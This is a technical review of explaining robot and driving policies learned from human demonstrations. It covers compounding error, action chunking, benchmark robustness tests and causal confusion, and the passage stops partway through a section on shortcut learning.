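# Explaining control policies learned from human demonstrations

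## Policies learned from demonstrations and what it means to explain one

Imitation learning is a family of methods for training a machine to perform a task from recordings of a person or another system performing it. Engineers use it for robot arms, self-driving cars and game-playing programs, mostly where demonstrating the task is easier than writing a formula for success. The result is usually a neural network, which uses millions of numerical weights to compute the machine's next action from what it senses, and outputs the action without an explanation. Research on explaining these networks tries to find out why they produce the actions they do, and in particular whether a network learned to respond to what the demonstrator was responding to or only to something that happened to accompany it in the recordings.

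In *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021), one person used remote control, or teleoperation, to make a real robot arm move a drink can from a large bin into a smaller one 200 times. At each moment the computer stored an observation and an action. The observation consisted of images from a camera in front of the arm and another on its wrist, together with the position of the gripper and its fingers. The action was the command the operator gave. In the simulated version of the task, an action consists of seven numbers, sent 20 times a second. Three set where the gripper should move, three set how it should turn, and one opens or closes the fingers.

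A demonstration is a complete recording of observations and actions. The researchers used the 200 demonstrations to train a policy, the function that takes in observations and returns an action. The policy then controlled the arm without the operator. Each such run is called a rollout, and the policy got the can into the target bin in 22 of 30 rollouts (73.3%). The task is still in use, and *Progress-Guided Preference Generation for Aligning Generative Control Policies* (2026) includes the simulated version among its five test tasks.

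### How copying works and how it goes wrong

Behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, treats the recordings as a stack of worked examples. Each example pairs an observation *o* with the action *a* that the demonstrator took at that moment, and training searches for the policy π with the smallest average error:

minimise over π: E[ ‖a − π(o)‖² ]

E stands for the average over all recorded pairs, and ‖a − π(o)‖² is the squared distance between the demonstrator's action and the policy's. Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Attentive Feature Aggregation*, train robot policies to minimize this quantity. Other versions replace the squared distance with another measure, such as the probability that the policy assigns to the demonstrator's action. The formula has no term for the task, so the can, the bin and the goal affect it only through the operator's actions. Any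 feature of the observation that helps to predict those actions lowers the error, regardless of what the operator intended.

The formula also leaves out what happens once the policy controls the robot. A policy's actions determine its next observations, whereas an image classifier that mislabels one photograph receives the same next photograph regardless. Suppose the gripper drifts a centimetre to the left of where the operator would have held it. The camera now shows a view that appears in few or none of the recordings, so the next action is more likely to be wrong, and that error moves the arm further off. A gap between the situations in the training data and those met in use is called distribution shift, and the build-up of errors that results from it is called compounding error.

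*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives an upper bound of T²ε on the expected number of mistakes over T steps for a policy that errs with probability ε per step in the situations the demonstrator visits. The first mistake can come at any of the T steps, and in the worst case the policy never returns to situations the demonstrator visited and errs at every remaining step. A 20-second task at 20 actions a second has 400 steps. With an error rate of one in a thousand, a policy would average 0.4 mistakes per run if mistakes had no effect on later steps, whereas the bound is 160.

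The T²ε bound suits tasks where a policy chooses from a fixed set of actions and can match the demonstrator's choice exactly. A robot's commands vary continuously, and *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that the error in execution can then grow exponentially with the length of the task. This holds even when disturbances die away by themselves and the demonstrator acts smoothly and predictably, as long as the learned policy is equally simple. Demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of situations avoid the problem.

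A policy's accuracy on recorded demonstrations is a poor guide to its behaviour. When Mandlekar and colleagues picked the version of a simulated policy with the lowest error on held-out demonstrations, it performed 10% to 100% worse than the best version from the same training run.

Ross and colleagues' remedy, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), collects data from the missing situations. Each round runs the current policy, an expert supplies the right action for every state it reaches, and the policy is retrained on all the data gathered so far. After enough rounds, mistakes grow only in proportion to T, provided the expert can recover quickly from a mistake.

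DAgger needs an expert on call. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, took a route that does without one, known as GAIL, in which two networks train against each other. The discriminator receives pairs of states and actions, some from the demonstrations and some from the policy's own rollouts, and learns to tell them apart. The policy learns by trial and error to produce pairs that the discriminator mistakes for the demonstrator's. If D(s, a) is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a pair came from the policy, the contest is over the quantity

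E_policy[ log D(s, a) ] + E_demonstrator[ log(1 − D(s, a)) ]

which the discriminator's training pushes up and the policy's training pushes down. (The full objective adds a term that favours some randomness in the policy.) Because the comparison covers states that the policy itself reaches, drifting off course now carries a penalty. On a simulated humanoid GAIL matched the demonstrator with every amount of data that Ho and Ermon tried, while behaviour cloning never passed 60% of the demonstrator's performance. The cost is a large number of rollouts during training.

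Most robot policies today are again trained by behaviour cloning, with larger networks and a different kind of output. *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (Zhao, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) introduced the action-chunking transformer (ACT), which predicts a chunk of several future actions at once. From about ten minutes of teleoperated demonstrations per task, it learned jobs such as slotting a battery into place with 80–90% success. A diffusion policy starts from random numbers and refines them step by step into a sequence of actions, which lets it represent several ways of doing the same thing. A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes a written instruction along with the camera images, so one network can handle many tasks. According to *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues,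 2026), nearly every large-scale effort to train robot policies since ACT has used chunks.

Chunking makes it harder to say what caused an action. When a robot carries out the seventh action of a chunk, it is following a choice the policy made from an image six steps old, not the current one. Old observations can even be more useful than current ones. Lazzati and colleagues trained policies on human demonstrations of 90 simulated household tasks and found that the observation from ten steps earlier predicted the demonstrator's action best. Policies that chose one action at a time succeeded in 68.9% of rollouts when they used the current observation and 94.0% when they used an outdated one. Policies that used chunking succeeded in 89.2%.

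That last figure is evidence against Zhao and colleagues' explanation of why their chunking method works, which was that making fewer decisions gives errors fewer chances to build up. A policy with delayed observations makes just as many decisions as an ordinary one. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) does give theoretical support for chunking, proving that fairly short chunks keep errors from growing exponentially in stable systems. But three years after chunking was introduced, researchers still disagreed about why it works on real tasks.

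### What there is to explain

A success rate doesn't show what the policy responds to. When Mandlekar and colleagues retrained the can policy without its wrist camera, success fell from 73.3% to 43.3%. The wrist view clearly matters, but the policy could be using the rim of the can, the gap between the fingers or a shadow on the floor of the bin.

A local explanation covers one action in one situation, such as why the gripper closed at a particular moment. It might highlight the part of the wrist image where the can meets the finger. A global explanation describes the policy's behaviour as a whole, perhaps as a rule: descend over the can, close at a certain height, carry it across, release. A data-level explanation identifies the demonstrations that made the policy act as it does. For example, a handful of demonstrations may be the reason the arm always approaches from the left. In *Explaining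 Imitation Learning through Frames*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) look for data-level explanations in two Atari games by deleting random stretches of the demonstrations, retraining the policy and measuring how its score changes.

A good answer at one level can leave questions at the other levels unanswered. The rule about descending and closing may hold on almost every rollout and still not explain the eight that failed. A list of influential demonstrations shows where a behavior came from, but not which feature of those recordings the policy learned to rely on.

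Some research uses imitation to explain the demonstrator. *Explaining by Imitating* (Hüyük, Tekin and colleagues, 2023) fits a readable model to records of how doctors diagnose Alzheimer's disease. The model represents a doctor's beliefs as probabilities over a few possible patient conditions and updates them after each test result. Each available action has its own point in the space of possible beliefs, and the doctor is most likely to take the action whose point is nearest to their current beliefs. A reader can see how strongly a doctor must suspect, say, mild cognitive impairment before ordering a follow-up test. Because the model is meant for auditing people, it allows for biased beliefs and poor choices.

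An account of that kind could be entirely right about the demonstrator but wrong about a network trained on the same records, as one of the tasks that Lazzati and colleagues studied shows. People who teleoperate a robot to open a drawer tend to stop for several steps when the gripper reaches the handle, perhaps to make sure that it has hold. A chunking policy can reproduce the pause from an image taken before the pause began, and nothing the camera sees during the wait can then change the rest of the chunk. The operator and the policy look the same on the recordings, but if the grip slipped, the operator would notice, while the policy would pull anyway until its next chunk.

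Comparing the policy's reasons with the demonstrator's requires knowing both, but recordings mostly don't include the demonstrator's reasons. They contain what the demonstrator did and what the sensors registered. Mandlekar and colleagues point out that the control device, the demonstrator's earlier actions and the history of the episode may all influence what they do next, and a single observation leaves most of this out.

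### Faithful and plausible explanations

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation identifies what determines the policy's actions. An experimenter can test it by changing the scene. If the explanation for a grasp is the can's rim, then hiding the rim should change the action, and changing the bin's colour should not.

A plausible explanation agrees with what a person would expect, but it may not be faithful. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a driving policy that brakes only when the brake light on its own dashboard is lit, because the light and the braking always occurred together in the recordings. Most people would wrongly accept the explanation that this policy brakes for the pedestrian ahead. A faithful heatmap, with its one bright spot on the dashboard, would look like a fault in the method. Plausibility is therefore weakest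 as evidence when the policy is doing something no sensible person would do, which is when someone most needs the explanation. The same caution applies to a readable substitute such as a decision tree, which can agree with the network on nearly every action but compute those actions differently.

Studies often report the two properties together. Zheng and colleagues remark that the moments their method rates as important in the game Breakout, such as the ball's rebounds off the walls and paddle, resemble the strategy people might use, which makes the result plausible. Their stronger evidence comes from a separate test. When data were scarce, policies trained on only the highest-rated moments outscored policies trained on the same number of the lowest-rated ones.

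### Demonstrators that are not people

In much of this research, the demonstrator is itself a program. Ho and Ermon's demonstrations came from policies trained by reinforcement learning, as did those of Zheng and colleagues. De Haan and colleagues generated theirs synthetically for their benchmark tasks, and Tsagkas and colleagues used hand-written control scripts in simulation. Programs can produce demonstrations with little human effort, and they are also useful for studying explanations. An experimenter can give a program altered observations thousands of times and record what it does, which makes it far easier to establish why a program acted as it did than why a person did.

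Findings from machine demonstrators may not carry over to human ones, however, so the sections that follow identify the demonstrator in each study. On the simulated can task, Mandlekar and colleagues compared behaviour cloning, using a network with memory, with BCQ, a reinforcement learning method that learns only from recordings. When both learned from recordings of a program at various stages of its training, BCQ succeeded in 75.3% of rollouts and behaviour cloning in 68.7%. When they learned from recordings of six people of varying skill, behaviour cloning succeeded in every rollout and BCQ in 62.7%.

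## Why research has measured performance and neglected explanation

Imitation learning papers mostly judge a training method by how well its policies perform. In 2023 Zheng and colleagues complained that researchers kept adopting more complex networks to raise their scores, and paid less attention to what the agents had learned from the demonstrations. They made the complaint while introducing their own method and gave no count of papers, so it is an informed impression.

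Zheng and colleagues sorted the few earlier explanation studies into two kinds. Some use white-box models, which are simple enough for a person to read. Leech (2019) combined imitation learning with logical automata to represent a task as a small diagram of named states and the transitions between them. Bewley and colleagues (2020) recorded what a trained agent did with each input and fitted a decision tree to its choices. Other studies analyse pixels, usually by laying a heatmap over the input image. The main example is xGAIL (Pan and colleagues, 2020), which explains a GAIL policy for a passenger-seeking task. Zheng and colleagues add that some researchers had already studied image features without presenting the work as explanation, including de Haan and colleagues, who described the dashboard brake light. None of this work identifies which moments in the demonstrations mattered, which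 is what Zheng and colleagues set out to do.

### Where the effort went in the closest field

Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a reward by trial and error, has a much larger literature on explanation. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers from before 2025. It counts 176 works that explain a policy as a whole, 90 that explain single actions and only 13 that explain a sequence of actions (some works fall under more than one heading). Half of the 176 produce a readable policy, either by training one directly or by fitting one to copy a neural network. Of the 90 works on single actions, 32 use saliency maps, which are heatmaps showing which parts of the image affect the agent's choice.

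Saulières suggests that sequences of decisions get little attention because the field took its methods from research on classifiers, which make one decision at a time. This is a loss for imitation learning, where behavior such as the pause at the drawer handle can't be understood from any single image.

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) examined a sample of 49 papers, only two of which traced an agent's behaviour to particular training data. This gap matters more for a cloned policy, which has only its demonstrations, than for a reinforcement learning agent, which at least has a reward function that someone can inspect.

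### Likely causes

*Explaining Imitation Learning*, a doctoral thesis (Zheng, 2024), describes two obstacles to explanation. First, imitation learning relies mainly on images, which require a deep network to process. A decision tree can test whether the gripper is above the can, but only if another component has already located both from the pixels. Second, many explanation tools assume that a model is tested on examples held back from training, as classifiers normally are. Researchers usually train an imitation policy on all the demonstrations and then score it on how it acts in an environment.

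Both surveys document another obstacle, the lack of an agreed way to score explanations. Milani and colleagues found methods tested on anything from toy control problems to hospital data, and called for shared benchmarks. Only 12 of the 49 papers they reviewed included a user study. Four years later, Saulières still found no unified way to compare methods. Of 238 papers squarely in the field, 55 compared their explanations with another method's and 55 included a user study. The share with user studies is about a quarter in both surveys, but the later survey also covers older papers, so the comparison can't show whether user studies became more common.

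Performance does have an agreed score, which for VLAs is the success rate on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks with demonstrations that people recorded by teleoperation. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) states that virtually all recent VLA studies report results on it. *Dual-Source Latent Memory Weaving for Vision-Language-Action Models* (July 2026) still presented a new design by its average LIBERO score of 97.6%, 1.1 points above one rival's. Even work on explanation uses success rates. Zheng, Zhou and Chen (2024), in *Interpretable Robotic Manipulation from Language*, built a robot agent that sorts its behaviour into skills a person can match to words, and compared it with other agents by success rate on eight tasks.

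Such benchmarks probably drew effort away from explanation, though this is an inference. Researchers can easily show that a new network is an improvement by reporting a table of success rates, but they have no comparable way to show that a new explanation method is.

The evidence that readable models perform worse is mixed. Milani and colleagues describe a method that trains a "soft" decision tree, in which an input can follow each branch to some degree, and then converts it into an ordinary tree, which loses some performance. Saulières reports that the same trees performed well compared with a neural network. But one of the tasks was balancing a pole on a cart, where the input is four numbers rather than camera images. Readable models seem likely to lose more performance on images, given the first obstacle in Zheng's thesis, but that too is an inference.

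Testing an explanation can also take a great deal of computation. To find out which parts of the demonstrations mattered, Zheng and colleagues trained 100 policies for each combination of five random seeds and five amounts of deleted data, then ran each policy 20 times. That comes to 2,500 policies and 50,000 rollouts for one training method on one game. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) used more than 420,000 rollouts to study the internal activity of six robot policies. By comparison, the standard LIBERO protocol runs a policy 50 times per task. The amount of computation may have discouraged researchers from testing explanations, but this is a guess.

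### The case for testing without understanding

There is a good argument that researchers were right to prioritize performance. An engineer can run a policy a thousand times and count the failures without knowing how it works, and that count measures what the robot's owner cares about. An explanation can be plausible but false, and even a faithful one leaves open whether the robot will drop an object. If a policy succeeds in every condition where it will be used, why it works hardly matters in practice.

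Testing can guide repairs as well. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, altered the LIBERO tasks in seven ways, such as moving the camera or changing the light, and produced 10,030 variants. They then gave one VLA further training on more than 20,000 successful recordings from varied scenes. Its success rate on the variants rose from 67.9% to 79.5%, and with a moved camera from 55.6% to 92.8%. The researchers found a weakness by running the policy and mostly fixed it with more data, without looking inside the network. (The repair worked less well when the arm started in an unusual pose, where success rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%.)

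### What the standard test missed

The argument depends on tests that resemble the conditions of use. The standard LIBERO test differs so little from the training data that a policy could pass it by memorising where to reach. It keeps the same instructions, objects and backgrounds, and shifts the objects' starting positions by amounts that Zhou and colleagues describe as imperceptible.

LIBERO-PRO, Zhou and colleagues' harder version of the LIBERO test, changes the objects' appearance, their positions, the wording of the instruction, the task itself or the surroundings. They tested OpenVLA, an open-source VLA, and Physical Intelligence's π0 and π0.5. Zhou and colleagues put existing models' success on the standard test at over 90%, although Fei and colleagues measured only 76.5% for OpenVLA. When the objects' positions changed, OpenVLA and π0 fell to 0%, and π0.5 reached at most 38% on any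 group of tasks.

The failures are informative. In one task, the instruction is to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. When the researchers replaced the bottle with a can of alphabet soup, the policy picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle altogether, the gripper closed where the bottle usually stood. When they replaced the instruction with random letters, the movement barely changed.

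Fei and colleagues tested more models and more kinds of change. The table gives success rates in per cent for four of the ten models.

| Model | Standard LIBERO | Camera moved | Arm starts in another pose | Objects added or moved | Instruction reworded | Background changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 31.6 | 26.8 | 25.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 77.1 | 81.5 | 92.4 |
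| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 70.4 | 61.0 | 78.5 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 34.3 | 71.8 | 80.0 |

Three of these models score within two or three points of each other on the standard test, but up to 55 points apart when the camera is moved.

The 70.4% for π0 with rearranged objects looks inconsistent with the 0% from LIBERO-PRO. This is probably partly because LIBERO-Plus counts two changes together, adding distracting objects and moving the target. Extra objects hardly affected π0's success rate, but moving the target greatly reduced it. Distance also matters, since in Zhou and colleagues' tests π0 still had some success after small displacements but none once the object had moved more than 0.2 simulator units.

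The policies appear to have used the images to recognise the scene but relied on a remembered location for the object. Grant and colleagues found internal activity tied to absolute positions in the workspace. Zhou and colleagues' conclusion that the models had memorised movements by rote is a little too strong, because success fell to nearly zero when Fei and colleagues blacked out every image.

### When a good score has a bad cause

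Rewording the instructions did less damage than most of the other changes, but OpenVLA-OFT coped with new wording by ignoring the instructions, not by understanding them. When Fei and colleagues gave it no instruction at all, its success rate hardly changed on the group of LIBERO tasks that varies the objects. They then asked for a different object in the same scene, tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup. Success dropped almost to zero, and the policy tended to carry on with the original task.

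Grant and colleagues found that this holds for only some tasks. With an empty instruction, OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded in 96% of rollouts on the object tasks, but its success rate fell from 98.8% to 12% on the goal tasks, where the goal varies. They concluded that language has an effect when the scene alone doesn't determine what to do. Fei and colleagues had reported a significant drop only on the long tasks, so the two studies disagree about the goal tasks.

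Either way, the score for reworded instructions was misleading until someone asked what was producing it. This is the best evidence against testing a policy without trying to understand it. Performance tests exposed the problem, but the researchers designed them around a suspicion about why the policy behaved as it did.

Testers also cannot try every combination of changes, because the number of combinations grows quickly. Fei and colleagues applied six kinds of change two at a time, with 2,000 trials for each combination, and success was consistently lower than expected from their separate effects. A policy that passes each test alone may therefore fail when two changes coincide.

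### Newer models and the complaint in late 2026

Robustness has improved a lot since these studies. *RoboSeed* (2026) tested a model that scored 96.75% on LIBERO and 80.03% on LIBERO-Plus with no extra training on the altered scenes. *ΔWAM* (2026) reached 87.8% on LIBERO-Plus, against 85.7% for π0.5. It succeeded in 96.2% of tasks when the arm started in a different pose, compared with 46.2% for the best model in Fei and colleagues' original benchmark results. Changes of viewpoint and large rearrangements of objects remain difficult for it.

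These figures weaken the claim that VLAs collapse under any small change, but they don't show that the models now act for the right reasons. ΔWAM may have scored 91.2% on reworded instructions because it interprets them correctly or because, as with OpenVLA-OFT, instructions have little effect on its actions. π0.5 does well on LIBERO-Plus but reached at most 38% when LIBERO-PRO moved the objects. These two results may come from differently trained versions of the model.

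The 2023 complaint no longer describes how much explanation research exists, at least for VLAs. Grant and colleagues list six other studies from 2025 and 2026 that alter a VLA's internal activity to see what it does. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) and *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) both appeared in October. Similar work on self-driving includes *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026) and *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026).

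The complaint that research prioritizes performance over explanation has held up better. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* offers a 3.44% reduction in the planner's error as evidence that its explanations are useful. It also never tests the planner while it is driving, so it can't show how the features it identifies would affect a whole drive.

Grant and colleagues argue that none of the six earlier VLA studies could show whether a policy was moving to the object named in its instruction or replaying a path to a location. Those studies changed one aspect of the policy's internal activity at a time and kept the task the same. In the training data, an object and its usual location almost always occur together, so a feature that seems to represent a soup can, for example, may equally represent the place where the can stood.

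## How a policy can match the demonstrations for the wrong reasons

A policy shows causal confusion when it relies on something that accompanied the demonstrator's action but did not cause it. For example, the policy may reach for the soup can's usual place when the demonstrator was reaching for the can itself.

De Haan and colleagues imagine two driving policies trained on the same recordings, one with the dashboard visible and one with it masked. Both match the recordings closely, but only the masked policy drives well. The other learns to brake when the brake light on its dashboard is on, and that light comes on only when the car is already braking. De Haan and colleagues treat worse driving despite more information as the telltale symptom of a policy that matches the demonstrations for the wrong reasons.

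Suppose a 20-second recording has 20 frames a second, and the driver brakes once for a pedestrian and later releases the brake. The light in each frame shows whether the driver was braking one frame earlier. The first policy, which brakes whenever the light is on, differs from the driver in only two of the 400 frames: the first frame of braking, when the light is still off, and the first frame after the release, when it is still on. Its accuracy is 99.5%, and it would do about as well on similar recordings held back from training. But when the policy drives, the light is off at the start, so the policy never brakes and the light never comes on.

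### Why the recordings cannot settle the question

De Haan and colleagues describe the situation with a causal graph, in which arrows run from causes to effects. The observation at time t has several parts, such as the pedestrian and the light. Arrows run from some of these parts to the demonstrator's action Aᵗ, and those parts are its true causes. The others are nuisance variables. Every part of the observation also has an arrow coming into it from

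Zᵗ = [Xᵗ⁻¹, Aᵗ⁻¹]

which is the previous observation and the previous action taken together. Zᵗ is a confounder, meaning a common cause that can make two things correlate when neither affects the other. If the driver was braking for a pedestrian a moment ago, the light is on now, the pedestrian is probably still there, and the driver is probably still braking. The light and the braking therefore go together although no arrow joins them.

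Once the policy takes over, the previous action was chosen by the policy instead of the demonstrator. This changes how the light relates to the correct action, but the pedestrian is still as good a reason to brake. Held-out demonstrations can't reveal the difference, because the demonstrator chose every action in them too.

Statisticians write the distinction with a "do" operator. The probability p(brake | light on) is high because it is calculated from frames in which the light happened to be on. The probability p(brake | do(light on)) is the chance that the driver would brake if an experimenter switched the light on regardless of the road, and the driver would ignore the light. De Haan and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, a model can correctly predict the effects of all such interventions only if it has the right arrows in its causal graph.

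"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" tests whether statistics can identify the causes of an expert's actions from demonstrations alone. It uses MountainCar, a simple control task in which a weak engine has to rock a car back and forth to get it up a hill. The paper adds the previous action to the observation as a nuisance variable, then measures how much information each variable carries about the next action. The two real causes, the car's position and velocity, carried 0.377 and 0.707 bits, and the nuisance variable carried 0.654, more than one of the causes. A standard method then checks whether each variable still adds information once the previous state and action are known. All three fell below 0.03 bits, which would imply that nothing in the observation caused the action. The method fails because the car's new state follows from its previous state and action, so the new state adds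 almost no information.

### What happens when a policy can see the previous action

De Haan and colleagues ran their main experiments on MountainCar, a simulated hopping robot called Hopper, and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. The demonstrations came from programs trained by reinforcement learning. One set of policies received the previous action as an extra input, shown in the Atari games as a small digit on the screen. The comparison policies received random noise instead, or the unaltered image in the Atari games. The networks and demonstrations were otherwise the same.

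All the policies reached nearly zero error on held-out demonstrations. The comparison policies approached the demonstrator's score as the number of demonstrations grew, while the policies given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to do so or never did. In Pong, the policy with the digit predicted held-out actions better than the comparison policy but played worse.

The researchers added the nuisance variable to these tasks themselves, so the results show that causal confusion can happen but not that it is common. For evidence from a more realistic setting, de Haan and colleagues reproduce figures from *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving* (Wang and colleagues, 2019), which trained policies to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Some of these policies received the car's recent positions. Lower perplexity means better prediction of the held-out actions.

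| Policy | Held-out perplexity | Distance driven | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With history | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
| Without history | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 | 3.38 |

The policy with history predicted better but drove only about half as far. Causal confusion would produce this pattern, and de Haan and colleagues call it strong evidence. But the table doesn't show which part of the history the policy relied on, and the collision counts vary a lot (±5.72 with history and ±2.55 without).

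### Cars that won't restart and policies that copy themselves

In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) found one such case, which they named the inertia problem. A car that is stationary at a red light in one frame is almost always stationary in the next. Their policies received the car's speed as an input, because without it they couldn't learn when to accelerate or brake. Some policies learned that a stopped car stays stopped, and never set off again.

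The demonstrator was a program with access to the simulator's hidden information, such as the exact positions of all pedestrians. Codevilla and colleagues counted the drives that failed because the car sat still, with no throttle applied, for at least eight seconds before time ran out. The share of such failures grew as they added training data. More driving includes more waiting, so extra recordings of the same kind can strengthen a misleading correlation.

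The remedy was to train the network to predict the car's speed from the image as well, so that it would learn to see when a car should be moving. In an unfamiliar town and weather with no traffic, the success rate rose from 66% to 90%. In dense traffic it rose from 13% to 24%, and some cars still got stuck. *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2023) reports that the problem is worst in policies that receive inputs such as speed or earlier driving commands, and that explaining the model's decisions helped researchers understand the problem.

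The copycat problem is similar. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) found that policies given past observations tend to infer the previous action and repeat it. Its remedy greatly reduced the problem on six simulated control tasks, but brought no significant improvement when the input was images.

Giving a policy an extra input can create the conditions for this. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (Guo, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a small network trained to correct the actions of the VLA π0.5, using moments when a human operator took over. In a simulated task of placing a soft pad on a target, π0.5 succeeded in 57.5% of attempts alone and 95% with the correction network. When the network also received π0.5's intended action as an input, success fell to 40%, worse than with no correction.

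The correction network was trained to predict the operator's action minus π0.5's. If the network receives π0.5's action as input, it can produce the second term by copying that action with the sign reversed. It must then learn the operator's entire action from a few takeovers, without benefiting from what π0.5 could already do. Guo and colleagues call this causal confusion. Their proof shows that the correction network is solving the same problem as a new policy cloned from scratch, which is a slightly different claim.

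### Finding the causes by intervention

De Haan and colleagues' own remedy is to try out different answers to the question of what causes the action. If the observation X has n parts, a candidate graph G is a list of n ones and zeros that marks each part as a cause or a nuisance. The policy is

π_G(X) = f(X ⊙ G, G)

where ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry, so that every part marked zero disappears from the input. During training, G changes at random, and a single network f learns to act under all 2ⁿ graphs. For Hopper, which has 14 inputs, that comes to 16,384 policies.

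The second stage runs some of these policies and records the return from each rollout. A linear regression estimates how much each part of the observation adds to the return, and the next graphs tried are more likely to include the parts that seem to help. On MountainCar and Hopper, the search found the true causes after tens of rollouts. GAIL also overcame the problem on Hopper, but needed about 1,500. In another version, the demonstrator labels the situations where the candidate policies disagree most. This version needed far fewer labels than DAgger but didn't work on the Atari games.

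The result is also an explanation. For Pong, a second network compressed each image to 30 numbers, and the search sorted these into causes and nuisances. De Haan and colleagues then replaced the nuisance numbers with random values and turned all the numbers back into images. The ball and paddles stayed the same, while the digit showing the previous action changed or became unreadable. But this explains the repaired policy, not the confused one. The quicker form of the search also needs a measure of return, and many people use imitation learning to avoid defining one.

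*Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to a simulated two-armed robot that passes a red cube from one hand to the other. A hand-written script provided the demonstrations, and six other cubes always sat in the same places. Removing those six cut an ordinary ACT policy's success rate from 89% to 23%. The policy still touched the red cube in 87% of attempts, so it had mostly lost the ability to lift the cube and hand it over. With the graph search, a policy's success rate fell only from 96% to 82%.

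It is less clear whether the ordinary policy suffered from causal confusion. The six cubes never changed, so they couldn't predict which action came next. The policy may have used them as landmarks for locating the red cube, or the emptier table may have looked unfamiliar. The search result doesn't help to decide, because it labels 153,600 values inside an image-processing network, which a person can't read as "ball" or "digit".

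### Is it really about causes?

In *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) agree that policies fail in these ways but reject the causal diagnosis. They attribute the failures to covariate shift, a form of distribution shift in which the inputs change while the right response to each input stays the same. In their account, the shift comes from feedback, because the policy's actions affect its later inputs. For example, if a car brakes by mistake, its next input shows that it has just braked, so the policy brakes again.

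Spencer and colleagues mainly argue that a confounder must be hidden to do harm. In de Haan and colleagues' graph, Zᵗ is the previous observation and action, which are both in the recordings. When the data include everything relevant, p(A | X) and p(A | do(X)) are equal. Behaviour cloning would then find the right policy, given unlimited data covering every situation and a network that can represent the demonstrator's policy. Spencer and colleagues blame the failures on too little data or on a network that can't represent that policy.

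The invented braking example partly supports them. Two of its 400 frames distinguish the light from the pedestrian, so a policy would have to use the view of the road to get every frame right. But it can get 99.5% of them right without that view, and feedback then turns the small error into a crash.

Spencer and colleagues also reran earlier experiments in which behaviour cloning had done badly, including those of de Haan and colleagues. Stronger optimisation and different networks produced reasonable results, which suggests that the original failures depended partly on how the policies were trained. That explanation is hard to reconcile with de Haan and colleagues' report that their policies had almost no error on held-out data.

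Both sides accept that hidden causes are a separate problem. Spencer and colleagues concede that a cloned policy can fail even with unlimited data if the demonstrator reacted to something the sensors missed. *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) also distinguishes hidden confounders from the problem de Haan and colleagues studied. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) gives an example with a single choice of route, so errors can't build up. Under training conditions, two confounded policies scored 0.721 and 0.688, against the demonstrator's 0.750, a gap about the size of the evaluation noise. The usual remedy for covariate shift is to give more weight to the recorded situations that the policy will meet. That can't help here, because the relationship the policy learned within each situation is wrong.

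The dispute matters a good deal for choosing a repair but less for explanation, since on either account the policy relies on a feature that predicts the action in the recordings and stops predicting it in use. Five years after Spencer and colleagues, Guo and colleagues note that each case has so far needed its own fix, unless an expert can correct the policy as it runs.

### Shortcuts in large robot datasets

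Newer robot policies learn from far more demonstrations, but that alone hasn't removed the problem. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, asked three such policies to put a spoon on a towel in a simulator. All three instead tried to pick up a Coke can, a task from a different part of their training data than the spoon task.

Xing and colleagues divide the factors that determine an observation into two groups. Task-relevant factors, u, affect the correct action and include the object's position and the instruction. Task-irrelevant factors, v, such as the camera's viewpoint and the background, don't affect it. A policy has learned a shortcut when its action depends on v. Tong, Chen and colleagues (2025) use the same division in *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* and write the ideal as P(a | u, v) = P(a | u), meaning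 that once u is known, v makes no difference to the action. They add that a network can learn a shortcut even when u predicts the action better, if v is easier to learn.

Policies trained on Open X-Embodiment, the largest open collection of robot demonstrations, are prone to learning shortcuts because of how the collection was assembled. Its more than a million episodes come from many separate projects, each with its own robots, rooms and cameras. Xing and colleagues examined 27 of the collection's sub-datasets and found that only 165 of 182,158 tasks appeared in more than one. A policy can therefore often guess the task from how the room looks.

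To measure how strongly u and v are linked, Xing and colleagues use normalised mutual information:

Ī(u, v) = 2 I(u, v) / (H(u) + H(v))

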